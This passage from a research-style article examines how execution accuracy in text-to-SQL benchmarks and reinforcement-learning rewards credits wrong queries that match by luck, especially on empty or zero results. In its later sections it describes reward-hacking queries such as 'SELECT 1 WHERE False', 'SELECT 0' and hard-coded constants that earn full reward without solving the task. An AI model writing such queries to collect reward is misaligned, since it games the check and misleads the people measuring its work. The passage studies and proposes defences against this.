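The 0.07 comes from *SIRIUS-SQL* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026), in which two models wrote 49,088 queries for BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. Only 1,043 returned no rows. The models score about 72% and 68% on their own, so roughly 30% of the queries were probably wrong. Even if every empty result came from a wrong query, only about 7% of the wrong queries returned no rows. That figure leaves out queries that returned a count of 0. The prompts also included example values from the database, which should prevent many mismatches like `positive` for `POS`, so a model that sees only column names would probably do worse.

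Developers already act on guesses about these numbers. *MCI-SQL* instructs its model to treat a zero as a sign of over-strict filters or bad joins, and gives the example of a search for charter number `40` in a column that stores `0040`. This makes sense if $w_1$ is high. Alpha-SQL, which *Memo-SQL* criticises for discarding empty results, in effect sets $z$ to 0. In the invented example, discarding every zero would remove 640 wrong queries and 400 right ones.

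### Yes/no answers and small counts

Yes/no questions have a similar problem. If a wrong query had a 50% chance of giving the expected answer, about 11% of matching answers would come from wrong queries.

The chance of matching a yes-or-no answer isn't really even, though. A "no" usually means that the query found nothing, so it has all the weaknesses of a zero described above, and a query with a mistaken extra condition can still return it. A "yes" needs only one row, so the containment argument works in reverse: if the correct query finds a row, any query that only drops some of its conditions finds that row too. With the invented numbers, 70% of wrong queries would return at least one row when the true answer is yes (if none of them failed to run), so a matching "yes" would be as weak as a matching zero. But a "yes" is easier to check, because the user can look at the rows.

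Some yes/no tests also have far more of one answer than the other. Rai and colleagues used a set of 360 questions of which 314 had the answer "yes", so a program that always answered "yes" would be right 87% of the time without querying anything. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), which tests how well models reason over tables, scores the model's explanation along with its answer because a correct answer, particularly to a yes/no question, can rest on reasoning that contradicts the tables.

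Small counts have the same weakness to a lesser degree. If the right answer is 2, a query with a small mistake might well return 1, 2 or 3. If $c$ were 0.1 instead of 0.02, about 2.4% of matching answers would come from wrong queries.

The invented $c$ may be far too low for small databases. Rai and colleagues wrote 1,814 faulty queries of 13 kinds for a simulated shop and ran each on one small database. Of these, 29.5% gave the same non-zero answer as the reference query, though the rate was much lower on larger databases. If $c$ is 0.295, wrong queries produce 6.9% of the matching non-zero answers instead of 0.5%, and the gap between zero and other answers shrinks from about thirtyfold to about twofold.

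Whether a wrong query matches depends less here on the range of possible answers than on whether the data contain the rows that the mistake mishandles. Queries that averaged over items instead of orders matched only 2.6% of the time. Queries that left out a needed filter on order status matched 39.7% of the time, and queries that ignored corrections to invoices matched 69.3% of the time, presumably because many of the questions were about invoices that had no corrections. For that last mistake, a non-zero match is about as weak a sign that the query is right as a zero match is in the invented example.

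### Which inputs have researchers measured?

There are many estimates of $p$, but they are slightly too high. On BIRD's development questions, Luo and colleagues report 68% for a single general-purpose model and 76% for their full system, but these are execution accuracies, which include coincidental matches. In the invented example, a model whose queries are right 80% of the time would have an execution accuracy of 81.1%.

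The best evidence for $z$ comes from reference queries that return nothing, but some of those queries are wrong. After Pihulski and colleagues repaired the mismatched capital letters in WikiSQL, 8.03% of its reference queries still came back empty, and counts of 0 bring the total to 10%. They leave the causes of the remaining cases to future work, so the share of true zeros could be well below 10%. That share also depends on what people ask. If half the questions at a clinic were about diseases that none of its patients had, and the other invented numbers stayed the same, 80% of the zeros would come from right queries.

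The figures for $w_1$ differ widely, probably in part because some models could run and revise their queries. Rai and colleagues measured $c$ directly, but only on one simulated shop and for faults they designed themselves.

Nobody appears to have measured $w_0$, which determines how strongly a matching zero suggests that a query is right. Rai and colleagues had everything they needed to measure it, but they excluded questions whose reference query returned no rows, only NULLs, or a single 0. Measuring it would require collecting questions with a confirmed true answer of zero, gathering the wrong queries that models write for them, and counting how many of those queries return zero.

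Until then, only the limits are certain. Suppose $p$ is 0.8. If $w_0$ were as low as 0.3, about 7% of matching zeros would come from wrong queries. If every wrong query returned zero, the share would be 20%, the same as the share of wrong queries overall, so a matching zero would be no evidence that the query was right.

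## How much of a benchmark score comes from wrong queries that match?

Several groups have measured what share of the queries marked correct by execution accuracy are actually wrong, whether or not the answer is zero. On BIRD, their estimates range from 9% to 41%. The estimates differ partly because the groups tested different systems and partly because they defined a wrong query differently.

### How Spider and BIRD score a query

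Most published text-to-SQL scores come from two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions over 20 databases. BIRD has more than 12,751 question-query pairs over 95 databases, according to the project's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. BIRD's test set is secret, so researchers mostly use the 1,534 questions in its development set.

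Spider's original score, exact set match, compares the model's query with the reference query without running either. A script splits both into clauses and checks that the clauses are the same. It rejects many correct queries because they are written differently from the reference, and it accepts some wrong ones because it doesn't compare constants. The clinic query that filtered on `positive` instead of `POS` would pass regardless of what was in the database.

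Execution accuracy has since become the main score on both leaderboards, but the two benchmarks apply it differently. Ascoli and colleagues point out that BIRD ignores duplicate rows and row order. Suppose the clinic's manager asks which cities its malaria patients live in. A query without `DISTINCT` might list Bradford 20 times and still match a reference query that lists it once.

Under BIRD's rule, two empty results match, and so do two counts of 0, but a row containing 0 doesn't match an empty result. If the reference query lists the Leeds patients and the generated query counts them, the generated query fails, even though both results support the answer "none".

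Whatever rule a benchmark uses to compare results, testing on a single database exposes a wrong query only if the database contains rows that make the query's result differ from the correct one. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) gives the example of a search for people aged 34 or over whose names contain "Alice". A query for Alices *over* 34 returns the same result if no Alice in the database is exactly 34, and a query with no age condition does so if none is younger than 34. People fill databases for their own purposes, so there is no reason to expect one to contain both an Alice who is 34 and one who is younger.

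Two equivalent queries match on every database, so testing on more databases can lower a score but never raise it. No finite number of them proves equivalence. (Tools that try to prove it directly exist, but they cover only part of SQL.)

### Test suites built from near misses

Zhong and his coauthors proposed a remedy called *test-suite accuracy*. A generated query passes only if it returns the same result as the reference query on every database in a small collection, which they build in three steps.

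1. They write near misses of the reference query, changing one thing at a time. For example, they raise or lower a number by 1, shorten a piece of text, swap `>=` for `>`, use another column or delete a condition. Spider's reference queries have 94 near misses each on average.
2. They generate random databases that fit the schema. If one column must refer to values in another, they fill the other column first. They also plant the constants from the reference query, and slight variations on them, among the random values.
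3. They go through the random databases one by one and keep a database only if it separates the reference query from a near miss that none of the databases kept so far could separate.

Write $f(Q, D)$ for the result of query $Q$ on database $D$, as before, and $N(Q)$ for the near misses of the reference query $Q$. The aim is to find the smallest collection $S$ such that

$$\text{for every } Q' \in N(Q) \text{ there is a } D \in S \text{ with } f(Q', D) \neq f(Q, D).$$

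The step-by-step search doesn't guarantee the smallest collection, but it gets a usable one.

Without the planted constants, the method would fail because of empty results. A database of random text contains nobody called Alice, so the reference query and most of its near misses would all return nothing, and their results would match. For the clinic, the planted values would include `Leeds`, `malaria`, `POS` and 2025. When a random database combines these values by chance in one patient, the reference query returns 1 and the query that filters on `positive` returns 0.

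On Spider's own databases, 5% of the near misses returned the same results as the reference queries. Zhong and colleagues got this below 1% by using 1,000 random databases per schema, and most of the remaining near misses turned out to be equivalent to the reference queries. They kept an average of 42 databases for each question. Building these took about a week on 16 processors, and running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes instead of 1.2.

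They then rescored 21 systems that researchers had submitted to Spider. Scores on the original databases were too high by 6.5 percentage points on average and 9.0 at worst. The average excess was 3.6 points on the easiest questions and 11.0 on the hardest. The order of the systems hardly changed overall, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but the correlation was only 0.82 on the hardest questions.

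These figures leave out mistakes like the clinic's. To make the results comparable with Spider's old score, which ignored constants, the researchers tried putting the reference query's constants into each generated query and accepted it if any version passed. This would have changed `positive` to `POS` in the clinic's query, so the real excess was probably larger.

Altered databases can't help when the reference query is itself wrong and always returns nothing. One of Spider's reference queries selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`, a reversed range that no number satisfies. One of its near misses replaces 90,000 with another small number, and its result matches the reference's on every database because both are always empty. Random data can also be unrealistic. In a table of basketball results, a random row might record a win for team A but a higher score for team B,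 and a query that sensibly compares the scores to find the winner would then fail.

Ascoli and colleagues object that test suites are slow and don't scale to large databases. But a smaller one may often be enough. When Zhong and colleagues looked back at the 21 systems, they got exactly the same verdicts from a single random database with planted constants as from the full collection. Wrong queries got through more because of what Spider's databases contained than because there was only one per question.

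### Databases built from the question

Test suites depend on the reference query for both their near misses and their constants. *SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) instead has a language model write the database from the question and the schema alone. It first asks the model three times, at different levels of randomness, which tables and columns seem relevant, and pools the answers. It then fills those tables with rows, including some meant to expose misreadings of the question. Finally, a model grades the result from 1 to 10 on qualities such as variety and valid links between tables. If the average is below 8, *SynSQL* tries again, up to three times.

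A generated query then has to match the reference query on both the original database and the new one. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the new databases, the scores of five systems on BIRD fell by 6 to 9 points.

| System | Score on BIRD's own database | Score when both must match | Share of accepted queries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-SQL | 72.1% | 65.8% | 9% |
| CSC-SQL | 71.1% | 62.0% | 13% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.2% | 60.4% | 13% |
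| RSL-SQL | 67.5% | 60.0% | 11% |
| OmniSQL | 66.8% | 58.5% | 12% |

The order stayed the same, but Gemini-SQL's lead over CSC-SQL grew from 1 point to almost 4. Among older systems on Spider, C3 led Graphix by a quarter of a point on the original databases but trailed it by more than 2 points when both had to match.

The largest drop came on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark modelled on business databases. GPT 5.4 solved 40% of the benchmark's 135 SQLite questions on the original databases. Its score fell by 14 percentage points on databases written by Gemini 3 Flash, a loss of about 19 of its 54 accepted answers. The sample is small, but the result suggests that coincidental matches are still a problem for strong models on difficult questions.

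A query can lose its match without being wrong. Habibollah and Rafiei checked 500 BIRD questions and found 84 for which the reference query returned nothing on the new database. In 40 of these, the selection step had left out a table or column that the reference query needs. One question asks for the trading cards in a set called OGW. The reference query looks up the set code in a table of translations, but the new database gives the code only in the table of cards. A generated query that used the table of cards would find them, but it would count as wrong because the reference query would return nothing.

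The same flaw can hide mistakes, because wrong queries match easily when the reference query returns nothing. So the drop of 6 to 9 points could be too high or too low as a measure of coincidental matches.

### Asking a language model to judge the query

*FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) replaces execution accuracy with a language model judge, GPT-4o in most of the tests. The judge receives the question, the schema, any background notes and both queries. If the two results match, it checks for mistakes that may not show up in the data, such as an extra condition or poor handling of NULLs and ties. If the results differ, it checks whether the difference matters.

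The researchers first had three SQL experts examine 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD. Half of the queries returned the same result as the reference query. The experts found that 21 of those 100 were wrong and that 17 of the other 100 were right. The judge's verdicts agreed with the experts' on 187 of the 200 queries, compared with 162 for execution accuracy.

A coincidental match can mislead a language model judge as well as inflate a benchmark score. The judge agreed with the experts on 88 of the 100 matching queries when the results were hidden, but on only 82 when it could see that the two results were identical. *The Stochastic Shift* describes a similar case, in which a judge that could see the results accepted a query with `UNION DISTINCT` where `UNION ALL` was needed, because both gave the same rows.

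Over 50 systems, FLEX scores were on average 2.6 points *higher* than execution accuracy on both Spider and BIRD. Kim and colleagues conclude that execution accuracy mostly underestimates systems, except on BIRD's most difficult questions. Their expert review doesn't support this very well. The two systems in that review averaged 56.5% on BIRD by execution accuracy. If 21% of their accepted queries were wrong and 17% of their rejected queries were right, their true average would be about

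$$0.79 \times 56.5 + 0.17 \times 43.5 \approx 52\%.$$

FLEX gave them 62%. Sampling error in a review of 200 queries probably can't account for ten points. The judge agreed with the experts 99 times out of 100 on rejected queries but much less often on accepted ones, which may explain part of the difference. If it misses many coincidental matches but restores nearly every correct query, its scores will be too high.

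### Comparing the structure of the queries

ETM, the method of Ascoli and colleagues, also doesn't use the queries' results. It turns each query into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and uses a fixed list of rules to rewrite the tree into a standard form. It counts two queries as equivalent if their standard forms are the same. Some rules apply only when the schema guarantees a condition. For example, `COUNT(*)` and `COUNT(dog_id)` are interchangeable only if the schema forbids NULL in the column `dog_id`.

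By this standard, execution accuracy wrongly accepted queries for 10 to 23% of all questions in Spider and 11 to 18% in BIRD, depending on the system. The system DAIL-SQL scored 50.1% on BIRD, but 17.4 points of that came from wrong queries, which were over a third of the queries it got credit for. ETM wrongly accepted queries for at most 0.3% of questions.

ETM is strict, however. Suppose no two dogs in a table share a name, but the schema allows duplicate names. ETM then counts a query as wrong if it works only when names are unique, even if the database's owner would never allow duplicates. An expert who knew this might accept the query.

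| How the researchers identified wrong queries on BIRD | Points of score from wrong queries | Share of accepted queries |
|---|---|---|
| A further database written by a model (Habibollah and Rafiei) | 6 to 9 | 9 to 13% |
| Expert review (Kim and colleagues) | about 12 | 21% |
| Comparison of syntax trees (Ascoli and colleagues) | 11 to 18 | 29 to 41% |

Running the queries on another database reveals only the mistakes that its rows happen to expose, so this method finds the fewest. The experts judged whether the query answers the question. ETM tests whether the query would match the reference query on all data the schema allows, which is close to the definition of query equivalence. The systems also differ, and those in the last two rows date from 2024 or earlier.

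Which system ranks higher can depend on the scoring standard. SuperSQL prompts a general-purpose model, while CodeS uses a model that its developers trained further on SQL. The two have almost the same execution accuracy on BIRD.

| Score on BIRD | SuperSQL | CodeS (15B) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy, in the ETM study | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| ETM | 33.1% | 36.2% |
| Execution accuracy, in the FLEX study | 57.4% | 56.5% |
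| FLEX | 64.1% | 57.0% |

CodeS is 3 points ahead with ETM and 7 points behind with FLEX. Both studies attribute the shift to the same difference in training. Models trained on a benchmark's queries learn to write in its style, while general-purpose models write more varied queries that often rely on assumptions about the data that the schema doesn't guarantee. ETM penalises these assumptions, whereas FLEX mostly benefits general-purpose models by restoring marks they lost for harmless differences. FLEX moved SuperSQL up to first place among BIRD's top ten, and it changed ranks across all the systems by about two places on average and eight at most.

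### Correct queries that lose marks

Many of those harmless differences concern the form of the answer. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the question is who has the highest score. One correct query fails because it puts the last-name column before the first-name column. Another fails because it returns two students tied for first place, while the reference query returns only one. Differences in rounding or percentage format can also make a correct query fail. Among the wrongly rejected queries from BIRD's top ten systems, 58% had acceptable differences in output structure, and 55% were compared with a faulty reference query (a query could fall into both groups).

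Exact comparison of results works especially badly for queries that call a language model from inside the database, for example to decide whether a film review is positive. In *The Stochastic Shift*, two reasonable wordings of that request found 9 and 11 positive reviews, and execution accuracy counted the second as wrong. Execution accuracy recognised 36% of the study's correct queries on one database system and 25% on another.

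Several scorers are therefore more lenient. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a score that allows missing or extra columns, since a request to "list customers" could mean their names, their ID numbers or both. The toolkit also accepts several reference queries for a question and uses whichever gives the best score. BIRD introduced a score called soft F1 with Mini-Dev, a set of 500 BIRD questions. According to the documentation for a CVS Health query tool, soft F1 compares results row by row and cell by cell, gives partial credit and allows columns in a different order.

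Lenient scoring accepts more ways to match, so it also gives wrong queries more ways to match by luck. If a question has two reference queries and one of them returns nothing on the test data, any wrong query that also returns nothing gets full marks.

### How many benchmark questions have an empty answer?

A coincidental match on an empty result needs a question whose reference query returns nothing. Benchmarks differ greatly in how many they have.

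| Questions | Total | Reference answer is empty |
|---|---|---|
| BIRD, development set | 1,534 | 2 (0.1%) |
| Spider, development set | 1,034 | 77 (7.4%) |
| WikiSQL, after Pihulski and colleagues repaired it | about 80,000 | 8.0% |
| Taffa and Usbeck's questions about scientific papers | 200 | 14 (7.0%) |
| GraphWalks, "Parents" problems | 100 | 13 (13.0%) |

The counts for BIRD and Spider follow from percentages that Habibollah and Rafiei report. In GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark with no database, the model reads a long list of links between points. In the "Parents" problems, it must name every point that links to a given one. Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, count 13 problems in their set with no such point.

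Empty results account for almost none of the wrong acceptances on BIRD. Matching by luck on both questions with empty results would raise a system's score by only about a tenth of a point. Those two questions probably don't include counts of 0, since a count returns a row, so zero-valued answers may contribute somewhat more. On Spider, matches between empty results could account for up to 7.4 points of a score, and a query written to return nothing would get all of them regardless of the question.

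Many of Spider's 77 zeros are probably false. Habibollah and Rafiei attribute unintended empty results in the benchmark to missing values and stray spaces, so the reference query sometimes returns zero when the true answer is not zero.

Their experiments also show that scores can rise when empty answers become common. For comparison, they had models write databases for BIRD in a single pass, without selecting columns or grading the result. Only 67 to 69% of the reference queries returned any rows on those databases. With the same queries, the five systems scored 78 to 85% there, compared with 67 to 72% on the original databases.

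Empty results can't explain the whole increase. OmniSQL scored 80.5% on the single-pass databases, where 30.6% of the reference queries returned nothing. Even if it matched on all of those questions, it must have matched on at least 72% of the others, which is above its usual 67%. When a small model, Qwen-3-8B, wrote databases with the full procedure, 26% of the reference queries returned nothing, yet the five systems scored only 68 to 75%. Wrong queries must therefore also have matched more often on the single-pass databases when the reference query did return rows.

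### Should two empty results count as a match?

Scorers that give partial credit need an explicit rule for empty answers. The usual measure of overlap between a set of answers $A$ and a reference set $B$ is the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If the reference set has four items and the model gives three of them and nothing else, the score is $6/7$. If both sets are empty, the formula gives $0/0$, so whoever writes the scorer has to choose a value. If only the reference set is empty, the score is 0 however few items the model gives, so a question with an empty answer never earns partial credit.

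Zou and Tang give full marks when both sets are empty and no marks when only one is. They also distinguish an empty answer from a missing one. The model must give its final answer on the last line, where an empty pair of brackets is valid. If that line is missing or malformed, or the model runs out of space before finishing, the score is 0. Without this distinction, a model that failed partway through would get full marks on 13 of the 100 problems.

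In text-to-SQL, a query that timed out can likewise look like a correct empty result if the scorer receives only an empty list. Hassanzadeh and colleagues' software counts errors and timeouts as incorrect.

The same software includes a score that counts a match only if both results are non-empty, to avoid giving credit for trivial matches between empty results. But if questions with empty answers stay in the total, a system that writes a perfect query for every question in Spider's development set can score at most 92.6%. The rule may also leave in some weak matches. If "empty" means a table with no rows, the clinic's two counts of 0 are non-empty and still match.

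The software reports this score alongside ordinary execution accuracy. If both are divided by the same total, the difference between them is the part of execution accuracy that comes from matching empty results.

Gashkov and colleagues used a stricter rule that counted every empty answer as an error. Under that rule, Taffa and Usbeck's system would have failed 14 questions on which its answers matched those of the reference queries.

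### The dispute over questions whose answer is zero

Rai and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving such questions out, and Orzechowski and colleagues removed five from one of their tests. Habibollah and Rafiei judge a synthesised database partly by how many reference queries return rows on it, so they treat an empty result as a defect in the database. There is a strong case for removing these questions if the only check is to compare results, because a matching zero is weak evidence that the query is right, and some zeros come from faulty data or faulty reference queries.

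The drawback is that the benchmark no longer tests whether a system can recognise a true zero. BIRD's development set already barely tests this, since a system that treated every empty result as a mistake would lose at most two of the 1,534 questions. Alpha-SQL, which discards candidate queries that return nothing, scores 69% on BIRD and loses almost no points by discarding them. At the clinic, the same rule would discard a correct query for the names of Leeds patients with malaria, because there are none.

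Removing questions with empty or zero results also makes the benchmark less like ordinary use. People ask whether any invoices are overdue or whether any patients reacted badly to a drug, and often hope the answer is no.

Benchmarks can keep these questions without crediting wrong queries by also testing each query on an altered database. Suppose a query must match on both the clinic's records and the copy with one positive Leeds patient. The query that filters on `positive` then fails on the copy, and a query that drops the condition on the test result in order to find records fails on the originals. Habibollah and Rafiei require a query to match on both databases, which has the same effect whenever the reference query finds matching records in the new one.

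This checks the query but not the final answer, because a system could write the right query, reject its result and give a different answer. Researchers could measure that by reporting scores on zero-answer questions separately. Zou and Tang do this for GraphWalks by grouping the "Parents" problems by the number of points in the true answer. In their best setup, GLM-5.2 solved all 100 problems on every attempt, including the 13 with an empty answer. BIRD's two questions are too few for a separate score, so researchers would need to write new ones and have people confirm that each zero is true.

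## What does a model learn when matching results earn the reward?

Developers also use execution accuracy to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the better attempts more likely. In text-to-SQL, a generated query usually earns a reward if it returns the same result as the reference query on one database. A wrong query that happens to return the same result also earns the reward, so the update can make that query more likely.

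### How an execution reward works

Many of these systems use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ queries. A program runs them and gives query $i$ a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

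The number $A_i$ is the query's *advantage*. Training makes queries with a positive advantage more likely and queries with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight queries to count the Leeds patients with a positive malaria test in 2025. Four are correct, two filter on `positive` instead of `POS`, and two leave out the condition on the test result and return 25. The correct answer is 0 on the clinic's own records and 1 on the altered database, which has one positive Leeds patient added.

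| Queries | Reward on the clinic's records | Advantage | Reward on the altered database | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Two that filter on `positive` | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Two that omit the test result | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

On the clinic's own records, the update reinforces the queries that filter on `positive` exactly as much as the correct ones. If all eight queries had filtered on `positive`, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the question. Groups with equal rewards are common even when the check is correct, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks.

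Training on a zero-answer question also favours strict queries over loose ones, because adding a condition can't change an empty result, while leaving one out can let rows through. The extreme case is a query that always returns nothing, such as `SELECT 1 WHERE False`, which reads no tables. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, point out that this query earns the maximum reward on any question whose reference result is empty. If the reference result is a count of 0, `SELECT 0` earns the same reward.

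Questions with nonzero answers can correct some of this. When the manager asks for all positive malaria tests in 2025, a query that filters on `positive` earns no reward, because it returns 0 and the right answer is 40. A model that trains mostly on questions like that can still learn to write `POS`.

### Errors that the reward can't detect

Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Blindness*, state the problem as a theorem. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, they define the reward's sensitivity to the error as

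$$RES(R, e) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|,$$

the difference in average reward between queries with the error and queries without it. If the sensitivity is zero, both groups have the same average advantage, so the update has no component aimed at the error. The error may still become rarer or more common by chance, or because it tends to occur together with errors that do affect the reward.

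The theorem is correct but narrow, and because sensitivity is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the reward favours queries with the error or those without it. In the clinic example, the two queries with `positive` have an average reward of 1, while the other six average 0.67 because two of them failed. The sensitivity is therefore 0.33, but the reward favours the error. The theorem's conclusion fits a comparison between a query with a mistake and the same query without it. If both return the same result, the reward doesn't favour the correct one.

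The paper tests the idea in a simulation with two adjustable error rates and no language model. Join errors began at 20% and condition errors at 30%. When join errors never changed a query's result, their rate was still 20% after 2,000 training steps, while condition errors fell to 0.4%. When 30% of join errors changed the result, their rate fell to 5.4% by step 500. So an execution reward can remove an error that only sometimes affects the result, but more slowly. Filtering on `positive` is an error of this kind, since it affects the result only when there are positive tests to find.

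### A third of the rewards went to refuted queries

Zhu and Choi measured how often an execution reward goes to a wrong query during real training. They trained Kimi-K2.6, a large open model, for 300 steps in a pilot run. Whenever a generated query returned the same result as the reference query, they passed both to VeriEQL, the equivalence checker that *SpotIt* also builds on. VeriEQL searches for a small database on which two queries return different results.

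It refuted 28.8% to 38.4% of the rewarded queries, with an average of 32.8%. The rate did not fall as training went on. In one example, the reference query averages a customer's order totals, while the generated query averages the prices of individual items. The results matched because each of that customer's orders contained a single item.

The system that came out of this work, ReViSQL-BIRD, gives refuted queries a smaller reward:

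$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the results differ,} \\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL refutes equivalence,} \\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL does not refute it.} \end{cases}$$

The effect of this discount depends on the rest of the group. In the clinic example, the correct queries would have an advantage of +0.73 and the queries with `positive` +0.24, so training would still reinforce the mistake, but less strongly. If all eight queries matched and VeriEQL refuted four of them, the formula would give the refuted ones −1 and the others +1. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in advantage when nothing else makes the rewards differ.

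Zhu and Choi kept the discount small because VeriEQL can fail. It gives no verdict on some SQL features, and they stopped each check after 30 seconds. In both cases the query keeps its full reward. They also limited the search to databases with at most two rows per table. On a table of two malaria tests, a query for patients with more than three tests and a query for patients with more than four both return nothing, so VeriEQL can't distinguish them. Empty results cause the same problem for the reward that VeriEQL is supposed to correct.

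VeriEQL also works from a fixed model of SQL, which doesn't always match the database software. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (An and Rigger, 2026) gives an example in which VeriEQL treats `AVG(age)` and `SUM(age)/COUNT(age)` as equivalent ways to calculate an average age. For two people aged 20 and 21, SQLite returns 20.5 for the first and 20 for the second, because it drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers.

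Because of these limits, the checker misses some wrong queries, which would make 32.8% too low. The figure could also be too high, because VeriEQL, like the syntax-tree method of Ascoli and colleagues, can reject a query because of data that the organisation would never store. Their method rejected 29 to 41% of accepted queries on BIRD, a range that includes 32.8%.

ReViSQL-BIRD scored 93.8% on one corrected version of a 498-question BIRD subset, compared with a human score of about 93% on BIRD's own test set. Zhu and Choi introduced the discount along with penalties for skipping a written check of the background notes that come with BIRD questions. The paper doesn't test the two changes separately, so the discount's contribution is unclear. Together, the two changes added 2.8 and 3.8 percentage points on two corrected versions of the subset. On a set of validation questions, adding the penalties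 reduced the failures caused by ignored notes from 8 of 33 to 1 of 23, so the penalties may account for much of the gain.

Correcting the training data mattered more. Kimi-K2.6 lost 5 to 7 points when it trained on BIRD's original questions and gained 5 to 7 when it trained on *BIRD-Platinum*, a set of 2,500 questions that SQL experts had checked and corrected where necessary. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports a similar effect with 600 BIRD questions, 372 of which needed correction. Across five models, accuracy was 5 to 12% lower after training on the uncorrected versions. A wrong reference query does more damage than a coincidental match because it also causes correct queries to go unrewarded. It can also teach a model to make the same mistake consistently. One model trained on uncorrected data used `DISTINCT` properly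 in only 5 of the 30 problems that needed it.

### Training sets without empty answers

BIRD-Platinum contains no questions with empty answers. Experts use a checklist to confirm that each question has a non-empty answer, and if it doesn't, they change its conditions until it does. A program then runs the corrected reference query and sends the question back if the result is empty, so `SELECT 1 WHERE False` earns nothing. But if the program only checks for rows, a reference query that returns a count of 0 passes, and `SELECT 0` still earns the full reward on that question.

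Yao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1*, gave a reward of 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a query that ran but didn't match, and 0 otherwise. They found that many reference queries in the BIRD and Spider training data returned nothing, and considered these a source of misleading rewards. They removed about 1,400 questions from BIRD and 1,700 from Spider because the reference query returned an empty result or took more than five seconds.

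The paper doesn't report how many questions failed each test, so these figures show only that at most about 15% of BIRD's training set and 18% of the Spider data have empty answers. Even these limits are uncertain, because research groups count differently. Yao and colleagues removed 49 questions from Spider's development set for the two reasons combined, but Habibollah and Rafiei's percentages imply 77 empty answers in the same set.

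Luo and colleagues also drop training questions with empty reference results, but for a different reason. They describe these questions as "zero-reward targets", which would give every query in a group the same reward, and a model learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. With a plain comparison of results, however, a full reward seems more likely than a zero reward, since any query that returns nothing would match the empty reference.

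Leaving these questions out means the model never earns a reward for accepting an empty result. ReViSQL's model can run up to five exploratory rounds of queries before it submits an answer. If an empty final result is always wrong in training, the model may learn to keep changing its query until rows appear. At the clinic, it could then replace a correct empty list of Leeds patients with a list of patients who tested negative. None of these papers tests for this effect.

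### A reward based on altered databases

In November 2026, Rai and colleagues tested a reward that is harder to earn by luck. The model explores one database, but the reward program also runs its final query on two or three hidden altered copies. Write $C_k$ for 1 if the generated and reference queries match on database $D_k$ and 0 if they don't, where $D_0$ is the original. The strict version of the reward is

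$$R = C_0 \times C_1 \times \cdots \times C_K,$$

so the query must match on every database. In a milder version, a query that matches on the original earns the share of the copies on which it also matches.

Each copy changes the part of the data that the question concerns. Some changes, such as adding new customers, alter the correct answer. Others keep the answer the same but expose a particular mistake. For example, a second order from an existing customer raises the number of orders but not the number of customers.

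Before training a model, the researchers tested the strict reward on 1,302 questions about their simulated shop. They used correct queries, queries with realistic mistakes, and queries written to earn the reward without working out the answer.

| Type of query | Number | Full reward on one database | Full reward with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,847 | 100% | 100% |
| Realistic mistake | 1,814 | 29.5% | 16.8% |
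| Returns the expected answer as a constant | 1,302 | 100% | 0% |
| Selects the expected rows by ID number | 235 | 100% | 23% |
| Returns nothing | 1,302 | 0% | 0% |

The altered copies cut the rewards for realistic mistakes by 43%, short of the researchers' preset target of 50%. Most of the remaining mistakes got through because the randomly chosen copies didn't contain the rows that would expose them. When the researchers chose copies with the known mistakes in mind, only 1.5% of the mistakes earned the full reward, but nobody knows in advance every mistake a model will make.

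The last row of the table shows why the study can't tell us what a model learns from zero-answer questions. The researchers left those questions out, so a query that returned nothing could never match the reference result. On a question with an empty reference result, the same query would have earned the full reward on the original database.

A larger database also exposes more honest mistakes. The share of faulty queries that matched on a single database fell from 29.2% with 50 customers to 0.8% with 500 and 0.24% with 5,000. On one database of 150 customers, about as large as the original and two copies combined, only 7.8% matched, a lower share than with the random copies. But every query that returned a memorised constant or selected memorised ID numbers still earned the reward. A larger database also can't help if the correct answer stays at zero, as it might if a bigger clinic still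 had no Leeds patients with malaria.

If the program that compares results ignores duplicate rows, as BIRD's does, 37.5% of the realistic mistakes earn the full reward, including all 203 queries that leave out a necessary `DISTINCT`. *DualSQL* (2026) uses a stricter comparison in its reward for this reason. But a stricter comparison of rows can't distinguish two empty results, because they have no rows to compare.

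Rai and colleagues checked whether published systems have the same weakness by running the answers of eight Spider systems on the test databases that Zhong and colleagues built. Of the answers that matched on Spider's own databases, between 8.1% (Graphix) and 14.9% (a system based on Claude) failed on at least one of these test databases. These figures are upper limits on the share of wrong answers, because some failures came from ties or ambiguous reference queries.

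### No clear gain from training

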